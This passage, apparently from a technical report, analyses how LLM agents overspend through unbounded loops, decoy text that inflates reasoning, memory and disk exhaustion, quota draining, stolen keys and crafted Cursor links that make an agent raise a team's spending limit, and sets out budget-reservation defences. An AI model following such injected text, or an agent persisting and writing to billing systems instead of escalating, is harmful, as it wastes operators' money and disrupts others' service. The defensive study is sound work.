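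The decision to retry can come from the model or from the host's code. *Breaking Agents* (2024), an early study of induced repetition, targeted the model's decisions by misleading agents into repetitive or irrelevant actions. When the code decides, the attacker only has to cause the failure. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes LiteRAG, an open-source project that asks a model for a plan until it receives one that it can read and accept. The code ignores reading errors and asks again, with no limit on attempts, time or tokens. An assistant published by NVIDIA has a similar loop. If the model's reply is empty, the program adds a message requesting a proper answer and calls the model again, so the conversation grows with every failure.

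Retries at different levels multiply. If the model requests a tool three times, the host calls it three times per request, and the tool's own software tries three times per call, one unreadable record causes 27 attempts.

Mandiant (2026), Google Cloud's security consultancy, included an accident of this kind in its September report on AI risk. According to Help Net Security's *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill* (2026), an accounting agent entered a loop and made more than 15,000 high-cost calls in less than an hour, which generated about $50,000 in cloud charges and disrupted business transactions.

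Churchill (2026) retells the case in a company blog post, *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill*, and gives the cause. A financial-services company used the agent to investigate anomalies in its ledger. The agent encountered a corrupted null value (a damaged entry where data was missing), and the formatting tool it called to handle the record failed. The agent then kept trying to force a correction instead of passing the record to a person.

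These figures imply more than four calls a second at an average of about $3.33 each. Model calls usually take seconds, so the agent probably made many at once. The price suggests very large inputs or expensive services besides the model. The manufacturer's rate limit of ten calls a minute would have allowed 600 calls in an hour, or about $2,000 at that price. That is still a lot to spend on one bad record, but the limit would have given someone time to notice.

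A spending limit would not have addressed all the damage. Churchill blames the disrupted transactions on the agent's ability to write directly to billing databases, and recommends that such an agent only propose corrections, and that a person or a separate check apply them.

### Text that prolongs hidden reasoning

Users may never see the reasoning a model generates before it answers, but providers generally charge for it as output. *OverThink* (2025), the decoy attack that Zhou and colleagues used for comparison, showed early on that outside text can increase this charge. The model works on a problem planted in that text as well as the user's question, but the user sees a normal, correct answer, perhaps after a longer wait.

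An output ceiling limits each reply, but the host may resubmit the poisoned page with every later call. If the model worked on the decoy up to a ceiling of 16,384 tokens in each of 30 calls, the output would cost $4.92 at $10 per million tokens. A model may well ignore a problem it has already solved, so this is the worst case.

*OTora*, a 2026 framework for testing agents, covers attacks that slow an agent down by inflating its reasoning or its tool calls while preserving the correct answer. In the first of two stages, the framework searches for text that makes the agent call a chosen tool, with or without access to the model's internals. This helps an attacker because a decoy has no effect until the agent reads it, and the choice of tool affects what the agent reads.

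### Tasks passed between agents

Suppose the stock-checking agent delegates each supplier to a sub-agent, and each sub-agent can start others. The 156 lookups in the earlier example then become 156 agents. If every agent makes ten model calls at 2.2 cents each, the total is about $34, although none exceeds a cap of ten calls. The host can prevent this by deducting every sub-agent's calls from the original run's budget.

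Agents that delegate tasks can also get stuck in a loop. One agent asks another for confirmation, the other confirms and asks for an acknowledgement, and each message is a reasonable reply to the last. If the conversation ends only when one of the models writes a closing message, it may never end. Hou and colleagues found 14 group conversations between agents that had no effective limit on turns.

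*Agents of Chaos*, a set of eleven case studies of agents with real tools, includes a conversation of this kind. Two agents told to relay messages to each other continued for at least nine days and used about 60,000 tokens, according to Aktagon's summary of the study (*Agents of Chaos*, 2026). Even if all of these were output tokens at $10 per million, they would have cost only 60 cents. The accounting agent spent more than 80,000 times as much in less than an hour, so a loop's duration is a poor guide to its cost.

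When given routine monitoring requests, the agents in the study also started background processes with no stopping condition. A timeout on the original call may not end these processes.

*Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent* (2026), which offers design advice without new experiments, recommends a detector that stops a run when it no longer makes progress. Such a detector would probably catch two agents exchanging the same message, but it could easily miss fan-out, where every call returns something new.

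### Finding unbounded loops in agent code

Hou and colleagues built IAL-Scan, a program that looks for these loops without running the agent. It first translates code from eight agent frameworks into a common description of model calls, tool calls, retries and handovers, because many of the loops don't look like loops in the code. For example, a LangGraph developer may create one by declaring that the tool node leads back to the model node.

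IAL-Scan then finds every circular path and checks each one for a costly call or data that keeps growing. If it finds either, it looks for a limit that covers the entire path. It doesn't count an exit that depends on the model's output, because the model may never produce that output. It also doesn't count a cap on an inner loop as a limit on the outer loop that keeps restarting it.

The scan covered 6,549 public Python projects and produced 340 candidates. GPT-5.5 reduced these to 74, and manual review confirmed 68 unbounded loops in 47 projects.

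| Pattern | Loops | Projects |
|---|---|---|
| Retries | 17 | 10 |
| Repeated tool calls | 16 | 11 |
| Conversations between agents | 14 | 13 |
| Workflows that return to an earlier step | 9 | 8 |
| Messages that restart the agent | 7 | 2 |
| Delegation, repeated agent runs or evaluation | 5 | 4 |

Hou and colleagues judged that 65 of the 68 loops could exhaust the money available for model calls. They confirmed the loops by reading the code, which shows that a limit is missing but not how often a loop keeps running when it should have stopped.

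The 47 projects are 0.7% of those scanned, but the true share is probably higher. The scan treats a framework's default limit as adequate, although LangGraph's doesn't count retries inside a node. It also excludes agents that make no progress for reasons that aren't visible in the code. The model that filtered the candidates was also inconsistent, keeping only 64 and 60 of the 68 confirmed loops in two repeat runs.

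### Filling an agent's memory and disk

Luo, Dai and colleagues tested 20 popular open-source agents for flaws that let a user exhaust the server's memory or disk (*Autonomy Comes with Costs*, USENIX Security, August 2026). Their attacker types requests into the agent's web interface instead of poisoning a page, although some requests make the agent fetch very large files.

Their tool, AgentDoS, uses *directed fuzzing*, which runs a program on many varied inputs, aimed at particular parts of the code, until something breaks. It first looks for operations that store data, then determines when the agent releases that data. It found 2,025 potentially vulnerable operations.

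| When the agent releases the data | Operations | Example | How an attacker exhausts the resource |
|---|---|---|---|
| After one request | 1,566 | Web pages loaded into memory | One very demanding request |
| When the chat session ends | 286 | Conversation history | Many requests in one session |
| Never | 173 | Downloaded files | Requests spread over many sessions |

For each operation, a language model writes an ordinary-language request that should lead the agent to it. AgentDoS sends the request, measures what happens and gives it a score:

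$$S = 0.5\left(\frac{1}{x} + L\right) + 0.5\,R - N$$

Here *x* is the distance between the code that ran and the target operation, and *L* is a language model's rating of how well the request matches the operation's purpose. *R* is the percentage of the machine's memory or disk that the request used. *N* is the number of times AgentDoS has already selected the request, and is included so that AgentDoS doesn't work on the same request forever. AgentDoS selects the request with the highest score and has the language model revise it, first to reach the operation and then to use more of the resource. It reports a flaw when the agent stops responding.

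This process found 36 previously unknown flaws in 16 of the 20 agents, including seven in AutoGPT and six in AgentScope. Fifteen of the 36 have received identifiers in CVE, the public catalogue of security vulnerabilities. Model fees for the testing averaged about $44 per agent.

One agent's download tool had a 30-second timeout, which in practice limited each file to about 300 MB, and a limit on the number of requests per session. But it never deleted the files, so about 34 downloads would fill a 10 GB disk. An attacker could spread these downloads over several sessions without exceeding either limit.

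Another popular agent kept every exchange in memory until the session ended, but by default it sent none of this history to the model. The context window therefore never filled up and couldn't act as an accidental limit on the conversation.

Luo and colleagues gave each agent only the minimum hardware it required, so a larger server would take longer to fill. Their tool, AgentDoS, probably missed more flaws than its reported detection rate of 94.7% suggests. That rate counts only known flaws, including two that they found by examining a sample of 103 operations the tool had not flagged. If the sample is representative, nearly 40 such flaws remain among all the unflagged operations and the true detection rate is closer to half, although an estimate based on two cases is very rough.

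An operator might need both kinds of test. For example, AgentDoS found no memory or disk flaws in Bisheng, an open-source agent platform, but Hou and colleagues found a loop in it that could keep calling a model as long as the model kept requesting web searches.

Maintainers generally responded with stricter input checks, size limits, timeouts and quotas. AutoGPT now limits each download to 100 MB and each run's directory to 1 GB, and deletes the directory when the task ends. The directory limit and deletion reduce the build-up of files that a timeout alone had allowed, although ten simultaneous runs could still occupy 10 GB. Developers told Luo and colleagues it was hard to balance security with usefulness. For example, an agent that reviews scientific literature may need to download many papers, and its developers can't easily predict which files it will need again.

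### Why intent still matters

Many defences work against both attacks and accidents, because both cause overspending when limits are missing. A $500 budget would have stopped the accounting agent whether the null value came from a faulty import or an attacker planted it. Repairing the record usually ends an accident, but an attacker can send another bad record, and can change it if the first attempt fails.

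AgentDoS found 36 of the 38 known flaws when it could revise its requests based on earlier attempts, but only 16 when Luo and colleagues prevented it from doing so. AgentFuzz, an older tool that also revises its requests but isn't designed to make them use more resources, found three.

AgentDoS had access to the agents' source code and could measure their memory use directly. An outside attacker would have less information about a commercial service, though slow responses could provide clues. An attacker can also install a copy of an open-source agent and rehearse on it. Finding a weakness may not require much expertise. Hou and colleagues gave Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, up to three minutes per project, and it found 50 of their 68 confirmed loops, along with many false alarms.

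Past accidents are a poor guide to the largest possible loss. With a limit of $5 per run, a malformed invoice that traps an agent once a month costs $5, but an attacker who sends 200 such invoices can cost the operator $1,000. The operator needs a limit across runs and a record of which document or page each agent read before its usage rose, so that someone can block the source.

Even with a good record, the wrong person can be blamed for a failure. Luo and colleagues describe an attacker who uses up most of an agent's memory or disk space and stops just below the limit. The next user's ordinary request then makes the agent fail, and that user appears to be at fault.

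## Draining a shared quota

An attacker who uses up a shared spending allowance makes requests fail for everyone who depends on it, just as filling an agent's disk makes the next user's request fail. A limit of $10,000 a month caps the company's bill, but an attacker who reaches it on the third of the month leaves the company without agents for about four weeks. If those agents process orders, the interruption may well cost more than the tokens.

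### Who shares the allowance

Providers often apply limits to a customer's whole organisation. According to Anthropic's *Rate limits*, the three standard tiers of the Claude API have monthly spending caps of $500, $1,000 and $200,000. When an organisation reaches its cap, Anthropic refuses its requests until the first day of the next month, unless the organisation moves to a higher tier. Reaching the cap therefore stops the stock-checking agent, the customer service agent and every developer's experiments at once.

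The host may mistake the refusal for an ordinary rate limit, which usually clears after a short wait, because both have the same error type. A host that checks only the type may keep retrying for weeks, although a more specific error code would identify the monthly cap as the cause.

Users share rate limits too. On the lowest standard tier, an organisation can send 500,000 input tokens a minute to Claude Fable 5.2, not counting text read from the cache. An attacker who gets one agent to make four uncached calls of 140,000 tokens each minute would exceed that limit and can cause refusals for everyone else in the organisation who uses that model. The allowance refills continuously, so the attacker has to keep making calls, whereas they only need to drain a monthly cap once. Because cached text doesn't count, an agent that rereads a long history can spend heavily without coming near the rate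 limit.

Team subscriptions can have the same weakness. In *On-demand usage flexibility for Teams plan*, a thread on the coding tool Cursor's forum, a customer complains that "one enthusiastic intern" could exhaust the whole team's pool. A reply in another thread, *Set each member's usage quota in the team version*, confirms that the Teams plan offered alerts for individual members but no enforced limit. Cursor's *Members, Roles, and Seat Types* now lists both a default limit for each member and a monthly limit for the team.

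Some people who use a shared allowance may not have accounts with the provider. Claude Tag, which lets people give Claude work in Slack channels, accepts requests from Slack users without a paid Claude seat. Anthropic's *Set a spend limit* explains that the organisation's shared balance pays for channel work. When spending reaches the limit, Claude stops and tells the requester that it couldn't finish. Administrators can also limit each channel's spending. Without such limits, one busy channel could use up everyone's allowance.

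### One run after another

A cap on each run doesn't limit the total across many runs, just as a cap on each call doesn't limit the total for a run. Suppose the manufacturer also publishes software for its machines. One agent investigates every bug report filed on the project's public issue tracker, and another answers customers' emails. All the company's agents share a pool of $10,000 a month, and the host stops each run at $5.

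An outsider can empty the pool with 2,000 triggers. If *B* is the pool, *c* the cost of each run and *r* the number of triggers per minute, the pool lasts

$$t = \frac{B}{c\,r}$$

At one trigger a minute, emptying the pool takes 2,000 minutes, or about 33 hours. No run exceeds its budget, and the attacker pays almost nothing to send the messages. Sending 1,440 bug reports a day would probably attract attention, but ten emails an hour might not, and they would empty the pool in a little over eight days.

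These figures apply only if every run costs the full $5. If an ordinary run costs 50 cents, the attacker needs 20,000 triggers, which takes almost 14 days at one a minute. If each message steers the agent into ten times as much work, the time falls back to 33 hours. Longer runs therefore multiply the effect of triggering more runs, and a tighter run budget helps by limiting how much each message can cost.

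### Dividing the pool

The manufacturer could give outside triggers a sub-budget of $100 a day, enough for 20 runs at $5 each. Outsiders could then use at most $3,000 over a 30-day month, which leaves $7,000 for the company's own work.

The sub-budget doesn't protect outsiders from one another. At one trigger a minute, an attacker uses up the day's allowance in 20 minutes, and genuine customers get no help for the rest of the day. The manufacturer could allow each sender only one run a day, but an attacker with 20 email addresses would still take all 20 runs. It could have an employee approve requests from new senders, but this would take staff time and delay answers. It could also screen each message with a cheap model call before starting a full run. At one cent each, screening 1,440 messages would cost $14.40 a day, but an attacker who writes a plausible bug report would still get through.

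Partitions also have drawbacks when nobody is attacking. If the manufacturer strictly reserves $100 a day for outsiders and they normally use $30, the other $70 goes unused. A ceiling avoids this waste because other users can spend whatever the outsiders leave, but it still blocks legitimate work on a busy day. If 60 customers report a bug after a faulty update and each report takes $5 to investigate, a $100 ceiling limits the agent to 20 reports that day, even if most of the main pool is unspent.

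Anthropic lets an organisation divide its API use into workspaces and set a ceiling on each. In Anthropic's example, an organisation may use 40,000 input tokens a minute and limits one workspace to 30,000. The other workspaces always have the remaining 10,000, plus anything the limited workspace leaves unused. Workspace limits can also add up to more than the organisation's total. Ten departments with ceilings of $2,000 each could share the $10,000 pool, and an attacker who drained one department's allowance would leave $8,000 for the others. But if five departments reached their ceilings, nothing would be left for the other five.

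An operator can also give each agent its own budget. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, lets its customers do this by assigning each agent a named identity, so they can restrict a runaway agent without affecting the rest. When an individual user reaches their budget, customers can switch that user to a cheaper model instead of refusing requests. The user keeps some service, though the cheaper model still costs money and may do the job less well.

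### What providers enforce

A "budget" in a provider's settings may only trigger an email. OpenAI's *Spend limits* distinguishes alerts, which let requests continue, from hard limits, which make them fail. A monthly amount becomes a hard limit only if someone also turns on enforcement. An older thread on OpenAI's forum, *How to Set Billing Limits and Restrict Model Usage for a Project*, quotes documentation from a time when project budgets offered only alerts.

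Google Cloud also has both kinds. Its *Manage spend cap budgets* describes caps that pause a service, such as the Gemini API, within a single project. On Amazon Bedrock, AWS's service for running models, customers have to set up the cutoff themselves. AWS re:Post's *Governing Amazon Bedrock costs* warns that alerts alone don't stop spending and tells operators to pair each budget with an action that does. AWS's example is a policy that automatically denies an account permission to create more resources.

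| Platform | Scope | At the limit | Delay in enforcement | Who can raise the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic API | Organisation or workspace | Refuses requests | None stated | Anthropic for the tier's cap, the customer for lower limits |
| OpenAI API | Organisation or project | Refuses requests if the customer has turned on a hard limit | Short, with slight overspending | People with permission to manage the settings |
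| Google Cloud | One service in one project | Pauses new requests and finishes current ones | Some delay, with overspending billed | People with a specific billing permission |
| AWS Budgets | Costs the customer selects, such as one team's | Sends an alert, or takes an action the customer has set up | Data updates typically 8 to 12 hours apart | People the customer authorises |

Even a short delay in enforcing a spending cap can be expensive. Stephen and Babar (2026) announced caps for projects in Google AI Studio in *Giving you more transparency and control over your Gemini API costs*. They said that the delay was about ten minutes and that users would pay for any excess in that time. At the rate of the accounting agent that spent $50,000 in under an hour, ten minutes of spending would come to more than $8,000. Google Cloud therefore suggests setting the cap slightly below the most a customer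 is willing to pay, but that margin would be too small for an agent spending that fast.

If an administrator lifts a Google Cloud cap to restore service, the cap won't trigger again that month unless the administrator also raises the amount. An attacker could therefore hit a $1,000 cap, wait for someone to lift it, and continue without that limit. Raising the cap to $1,500 when restoring service would keep a limit in place.

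For the Gemini API, a separate cap covers the whole billing account. Google sets it at $250 on the first paid tier, $2,000 on the second, and between $20,000 and more than $100,000 on the third. Google raises the tier automatically as a customer's usage and payment history grow, so an account's maximum loss can rise without anyone deciding to accept a larger one.

Some spending can also fall outside a limit. Anthropic warns that a limit on an organisation's default workspace might not count or stop certain uses, including sessions of agents that Anthropic hosts. The organisation-wide limit does cover these uses, so an operator who relies on workspace limits also needs an organisation-wide limit.

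### Who can raise the limit

A strictly enforced limit offers little protection if an attacker can raise it. OX Security's *Two Clicks to $1M* describes how a new developer at the company spent the team's monthly Cursor budget within hours in late 2025. The developer then discovered that an ordinary member could raise the team's limit to more than $1 million, and that the administrator received no notification.

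OX Security then showed how an outsider could both raise the spending limit and run up the charges. The demonstration uses two crafted links that open Cursor and pass it a prompt. When a team member clicks the first, Cursor opens the team's billing settings and saves a much higher limit. The second starts an endless series of requests to expensive models. The attacker needs no access to the team's account because Cursor acts with the member's permissions.

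The attack defeats the limit completely, though it requires someone to click both links. The $1 million is the size of the new limit, not an amount anyone spent.

OX Security notified Cursor on 3 December 2025 and had received no reply when it published its findings. ITPro's *Developer accidentally spends company's entire Cursor budget in one sitting* includes a response from AWS but none from Cursor. Cursor's *Spend limits* still describes a setting that allows only administrators to change the team's limits. When it is off, any team member can change them. OX Security recommends turning it on, which should prevent an ordinary member from raising the limit by clicking the link, though an administrator's click might still raise it.

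OX Security also criticised Bedrock for having no spending cap by default. AWS replied that this was not a security issue, since customers can set quotas and budgets and decide who may change them. The reply is reasonable as far as permissions go. A careless Bedrock customer is left without a cap, but Cursor's permissions let an ordinary member remove one that an administrator had set.

In OX Security's tests, ordinary users of three other products (Claude Code, OpenAI's platform and the coding tool Windsurf) could not change their team's spending limits. Anthropic's *Claude Enterprise Admin API reference guide* describes a queue where members can request higher limits. Software that changes the limits needs an administrative key with a specific permission, so an attacker who tricks an ordinary member can probably only add a request to the queue.

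### Generating text at the client's expense

A tool server can use the client's allowance more directly through an MCP feature called *sampling*. The server sends the client a prompt, and the client runs it on its model and returns the answer. This lets a simple tool summarise a document without its own model, but the client's operator pays for the summary.

With sampling, the server writes the model's prompt itself, so it doesn't have to persuade the agent to do extra work, as most malicious tools do. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, tested this with a server that offered to summarise code but secretly added a request for a fictional story to the prompt. The coding assistant condensed the result before displaying it, so the user saw an ordinary summary while paying for about 1,000 extra words.

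At $10 per million output tokens, those words would cost little more than a cent, and the server would have to add them almost 400 times to use up a $5 run budget. The experiment therefore demonstrates a small, hidden charge. Other assistants might show the full reply or warn the user. Unit 42 recommends limiting the tokens for each type of operation and how often a server may request text. The host would also have to deduct the cost of these requests from the run's budget to cap the total.

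The Model Context Protocol's maintainers are phasing out sampling. In *Deprecate Roots, Sampling, and Logging*, they explain that few clients support it, it is hard to implement correctly, and it exposes clients to prompt injection and data theft. Under the protocol's *Deprecated Features* (2026), sampling can be removed from the first version released on or after 28 July 2027. Before then, servers should switch to calling a model provider directly, normally at their own operators' expense.

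According to the Model Context Protocol's developer documentation, sampling requests sent this way already fail in the official Python software on connections that use the July 2026 version. Clients that connect under older versions can still receive them.

### Steering an agent or stealing its key

An attacker who steals an access key doesn't need the agent. The provider uses the key to identify which account to charge, and anyone who has the key can send the provider requests without going through the host.

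In February 2026, someone used a stolen API key to run up $82,314.44 in Gemini charges to a three-person software company in Mexico. Tom's Hardware's *Gemini API key thief racks up $82,314 in charges* cites a Reddit post by one of the developers, RatonVaquero, who said this happened within 48 hours and that the company normally spent $180 a month. Maruccia, in *A stolen Gemini API key turned a $180 bill into $82,000*, dates the theft of the key to 11–12 February.

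Average spending per day rose almost 7,000-fold. News reports describe a 455-fold increase because they compare two days of spending with a normal month. The thief mainly generated images and text with Gemini 3 Pro, and so benefited from the spending, unlike an attacker who only wants to waste the victim's money. Google initially responded that the customer was responsible for protecting its keys, and the developer expected the charges to stand.

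Keys may be hard to keep secret. Google's keys previously served as project identifiers, and some were publicly accessible. TechRadar's *$15K bill destroyed a solo developer's startup* identifies the extension of such keys to Gemini as the root cause of a series of thefts. In one case, a developer revoked a key within minutes of a billing alert, but the charges had already reached $15,400 because Google's billing data lagged.

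At the average rate in the Mexican case, about $1,715 an hour, a ten-minute delay allows about $290 of extra spending, and a delay of 8 to 12 hours allows $13,700 to $20,600. Google announced its AI Studio caps about a month after the theft. A low cap with a ten-minute delay would have prevented nearly all of the loss. But Tom's Hardware's *Google Cloud customer wakes up to $18,000 bill despite $7 budget* reports that an attacker sent 60,000 requests with a forgotten public key and exceeded a $1,400 spending cap.

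Rate limits can reduce the damage from a stolen key without ending it. In *Unexpected Gemini API Billing Spike*, a user of Google's developer forum describes more than a billion unauthorised requests over about a month. Google refused 99% of them, and the rest cost $6,909. If every request had succeeded at the same average price, the bill would have been about $690,000. Most requests from a legitimate application sharing this rate limit would probably have been refused too.

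The limits that help depend on whether the attacker goes through the host.

| Control | Outsider steers the agent | Thief uses the key directly |
|---|---|---|
| Step cap or run budget in the host | Limits each run | No effect |
| Sub-budget for outside triggers in the host | Limits the series of runs | No effect |
| Provider's rate limit | Slows spending | Slows spending |
| Provider's hard spending cap | Stops spending after any delay | Stops spending after any delay |
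| Key that works only from approved network addresses | No effect, because requests come from the host | Can block the thief |
| Revoking the key | Also stops the agent | Stops new requests from the thief |

Restrictions on network addresses may also fail. TechRadar describes a Japanese company that incurred about $128,000 in unauthorised Gemini charges despite restricting addresses at its firewall. A firewall controls only traffic to and from the company's own network, so it can't stop a thief from using the company's key elsewhere. The provider has to enforce the restriction on the key itself.

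A hard cap at the provider is the only control in the table that can stop spending in both cases without someone noticing the attack first. But if all the manufacturer's agents use one key in one project, a thief who reaches the cap shuts them all down. If each agent has its own key in a separate project with its own cap, a thief with the stock-checking agent's key can use up only that agent's allowance. The manufacturer can then revoke that key while the other agents keep working, unless the thief has also exhausted an organisation-wide limit.

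## Enforcing a cumulative budget

A provider's hard cap applies to a whole account or project, so it can't limit a single run of the stock-checking agent to $5. The host has to enforce that limit, deciding whether to allow each call before its cost is known. It can do this by reserving a generous estimate of the cost before each call, refusing the call if the remaining budget can't cover that amount, and charging the actual cost to the budget once the call finishes.

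### Reserving before the call

For each model call, the host follows five steps:

1. It computes the most the call could cost, based on the tokens in the complete input and the maximum number of output tokens it will allow.
2. It checks that the remaining budget covers this amount and deducts it. The check and the deduction form one *atomic* operation, meaning that no other agent can read or change the balance between them. If the budget is too small, the host refuses the call.
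3. It makes the call, with the output maximum from step 1.
4. It reads the actual usage from the provider's response and records the cost as spent.
5. It returns the rest of the reservation to the budget.

In the earlier stock check with 30-cent calls, each call has 140,000 input tokens and may produce up to 10,000 output tokens. At $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, the host reserves 38 cents before each call, then returns 8 cents because the model writes only 2,000 tokens. After sixteen calls, 20 cents of the $5 budget remain, which is less than the 38-cent reservation, so the host refuses the seventeenth.

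A host that adds up costs only after each call can exceed any budget. While the recorded total is below the limit, the host permits another call of unknown cost, so spending normally stops only after a call has crossed the limit. If one call can cost up to *m*, spending under a budget of *B* can reach almost *B* + *m*. With *k* agents making calls at the same time, it can reach almost *B* + *km*.

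An agent can greatly exceed its budget when its calls are large. *Agent Contracts* (Ye and Tan, 2026) describes a monitor that checks usage between an agent's actions. In one of the paper's tests, an agent with a budget of 40,000 tokens used 56,000 before the monitor halted it.

### A ledger that always adds up

*Bounded Autonomy* (Chen, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) bases its defence on budget reservations. All model and tool calls pass through a gateway in the host. The gateway saves each reservation to permanent storage before it sends the request, so a crash can't erase the record of a call already under way. After settling the cost, it releases the result only after checking that the agent may receive it.

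Their host divides a task into fixed subtasks, each with its own token account. At every moment, the ledger satisfies

$$H = S_{\text{settled}} + P_{\text{in flight}} + A_{\text{subtasks}} + A_{\text{unassigned}} + A_{\text{recovery}}$$

*H* is the cap on total tokens for the run. *S* is the usage the gateway has settled, and *P* is the amount reserved for calls whose token usage it doesn't yet know. The three *A* terms are unused credit in the subtasks' accounts, in a general pool, and in a separate pool for resuming interrupted work.

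The table follows one call through a ledger with a cap of a million tokens.

| Event | Settled | In flight | Subtask | Unassigned | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The run starts | 0 | 0 | 0 | 900,000 | 100,000 |
| The host funds a subtask | 0 | 0 | 200,000 | 700,000 | 100,000 |
| The gateway reserves 150,000 | 0 | 150,000 | 50,000 | 700,000 | 100,000 |
| The call uses 142,000 | 142,000 | 0 | 58,000 | 700,000 | 100,000 |
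| The subtask ends | 142,000 | 0 | 0 | 758,000 | 100,000 |

Every row adds up to a million because each event only moves tokens from one column to another. The gateway rejects any reservation that would make an account negative. Since no column can fall below zero, settled use cannot exceed the cap.

This reasoning depends on two assumptions. The first is that no call uses more tokens than were reserved for it. If the call in the table had used 160,000 tokens, the reservation would have been 10,000 too small. Chen and colleagues' gateway stops the run when it detects an overrun, but by then the provider has already processed the tokens.

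Every call must also pass through the gateway. If an agent finds an API key in a configuration file, or a script reaches a paid service directly from its sandbox, either can spend money that the ledger doesn't record. The operator therefore has to keep the keys in the gateway and block other routes to the same services. Chen and colleagues also assume that no attacker has broken into the host or the gateway.

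Their ledger counts tokens, so it limits spending only loosely. At the prices above, a million tokens cost between $2 and $10, depending on how many of them are output. A host that wants to enforce a $5 limit can keep the same ledger in dollars, but it has to reserve at the highest price that might apply. On Claude Sonnet 5.5, for example, it has to reserve input at $2.50 per million tokens, the price for storing it in the cache, instead of the ordinary $2.

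### Retries and lost replies

If every retry came with a new $5 budget, an attacker who caused twenty failures could cost the manufacturer $100. Chen and colleagues therefore fund each subtask from the general pool only once, and record the grant under an identity that doesn't change. A restarted or renamed agent gets whatever is left in the old account. The agent can't invent a subtask to get more credit, because the host fixes the list of subtasks before the run starts. *Beyond Single-Use Tokens* (2026) applies a similar rule to individual actions that a user has approved. A repeated request returns the existing record instead of new credit, even if it comes from a different agent or session.

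Recognising a retry can be difficult. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) points out that after a timeout, an agent may change the details of a request, split it in two or switch to another tool, so the new attempt lacks the old identifier. This doesn't weaken a spending limit if the host charges every call to the same balance, whether or not it recognises the call as a repeat. Missing a retry matters more for actions such as placing an order, because the same item could be bought twice.

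A subtler problem is that a lost reply can lead to overspending. *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) illustrates this with two workers who may make one payment each. Suppose the manufacturer's budget covers two paid database reports, one for sub-agent A and one for sub-agent B. B buys its report. A orders one too, but the reply gets lost. After a timeout, the host assumes that the order failed and returns the credit, which B spends on another report. A's original order then goes through, and the manufacturer pays for one more report than its budget covers.

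A longer timeout doesn't solve this, because the host can't distinguish a failed order from a delayed confirmation. Zhu and Wang keep the reservation in place until the system that received the request proves that the order either went through or never will. If no proof ever arrives, their protocol writes off the credit.

The same caution applies to model calls. Khan notes that when a host cancels a reply partway through, the provider's final usage report may never arrive. The safe response is to keep the full reservation. An attacker can exploit this rule to freeze part of a budget by running a paid tool that accepts requests and never answers. The cap still holds, but the run may have to stop early.

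### Three sub-agents and one balance

A host can check the budget before every call and still overspend if the check and the deduction are separate operations. Khan demonstrated this with three sub-agents running at the same time on Claude Haiku 4.5. They shared a budget of 60 units, each worth a thousandth of a cent. Each sub-agent estimated its call would cost 31 units, but the actual cost was 23.

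In the faulty version, each sub-agent checks the balance, makes its call and records the cost when the reply arrives. All three check before any has recorded its spending, so each finds 60 units available and makes its call, and together they spend 69.

Khan compared this with a counter protected by a *lock*, which lets only one sub-agent at a time check the balance and make a reservation. The first sub-agent reserves 31 units and leaves 29, so the host refuses the other two. In a third version, the host divides the budget equally before the sub-agents start.

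| Version | Budget | Sub-agents allowed to call | Units spent | Trials over budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared counter without a lock | 60 | 3 of 3 | 69 | 30 of 30 |
| Shared counter with a lock | 60 | 1 of 3 | 23 | 0 of 30 |
| Budget divided in advance | 60 | None | 0 | 0 of 30 |
| Budget divided in advance | 100 | 3 of 3 | 69 | 0 of 30 |

Dividing 60 units among three sub-agents gives each 20, less than the 31 estimated for a call, so none of them can start. With 100 units, each gets 33 and all three can start. The locked version would also have got more done if the host had made the other sub-agents wait instead of refusing them. Once the first call settled at 23 units, 37 would have remained, enough to reserve another 31.

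Like the sets of 30 runs in Khan's earlier test, these trials are close to one trial repeated. They show how the race condition works but not how often it happens in real deployments. The bug is easy to miss in testing because it causes no overrun when the simultaneous calls fit within the budget. With a budget of 100 units, the faulty version would have used the same 69 units and appeared to work.

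An attacker can trigger this flaw. In the earlier example of a web page that lists 300 supposed suppliers, all 300 calls could pass the check at the same time when only 3 cents remain in the budget, and together spend $6.60.

### Making the mistake impossible to compile

Khan's library prevents this error by using the ownership rules of the programming language Rust. Each value in a Rust program has one owner, and ownership normally moves when the program hands the value to another task. The *compiler*, which translates source code into a runnable program, then rejects any later use of the original.

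Khan represents a budget as a value that the program can't copy. Spending from it replaces it with a smaller budget and a receipt for the reservation, and splitting it replaces it with two smaller budgets. The program can't use the original budget after either operation. Khan wrote three versions of the faulty program in Rust, and the compiler rejected all of them. One gave the same budget to two sub-agents, one tried to copy the budget, and one kept using the original after a split.

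The ownership rules do not limit spending more tightly than a locked counter does. The locked Python counter in the table never overspent, and neither did a locked Rust counter that let the sub-agents share one balance. In a separate single-agent test, a four-line Python counter with the same cost estimate did as well as Khan's library. The advantage of the Rust version is that a programmer can't forget the lock.

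That advantage is real but narrow, because the compiler can check only one program and can't stop two copies of the host on different machines from spending the same money. None of the 21 projects in Khan's catalogue is written in Rust, and most are in Python. Their operators can get roughly the same protection by routing all spending through one well-tested function that checks the budget and deducts from it atomically.

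### Dividing a budget among sub-agents

Separate budgets avoid the race because no two sub-agents draw on the same balance. In Ye and Tan's framework, the budgets an agent gives its sub-agents must not total more than its own, and the same rule applies if the sub-agents delegate further. The host can divide the money equally, in proportion to the expected difficulty of each task, or according to what the sub-agents request. Ye and Tan suggest holding back 10% to 15% for coordination and unexpected costs. If the host holds back 10% of $5 and divides the rest equally, three sub-agents get $1.50 each.

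Fixed shares waste money when the work is uneven, and can be too small to use. If the host divided $5 equally among the 156 sub-agents in the earlier fan-out example, each would have 3.2 cents, enough for one call at 2.2 cents. Ye and Tan reduce the waste by returning unused money to a common pool, from which other sub-agents can draw. During an attack, however, the sub-agent drawing from the pool may be the one reading the poisoned page. A limit on how much each sub-agent can draw would keep it from using up the money the others returned.

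Sub-agents on different machines need separate shares even more. Zhu and Wang consider two machines that lose contact while each holds a copy of a balance with one unit left. Both can spend that unit, and their combined record may still show a plausible balance of zero when they reconnect. If each machine has credit that no other machine can spend, both can safely continue while disconnected, but neither can use the other's spare credit until they reconnect.

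### How much to reserve

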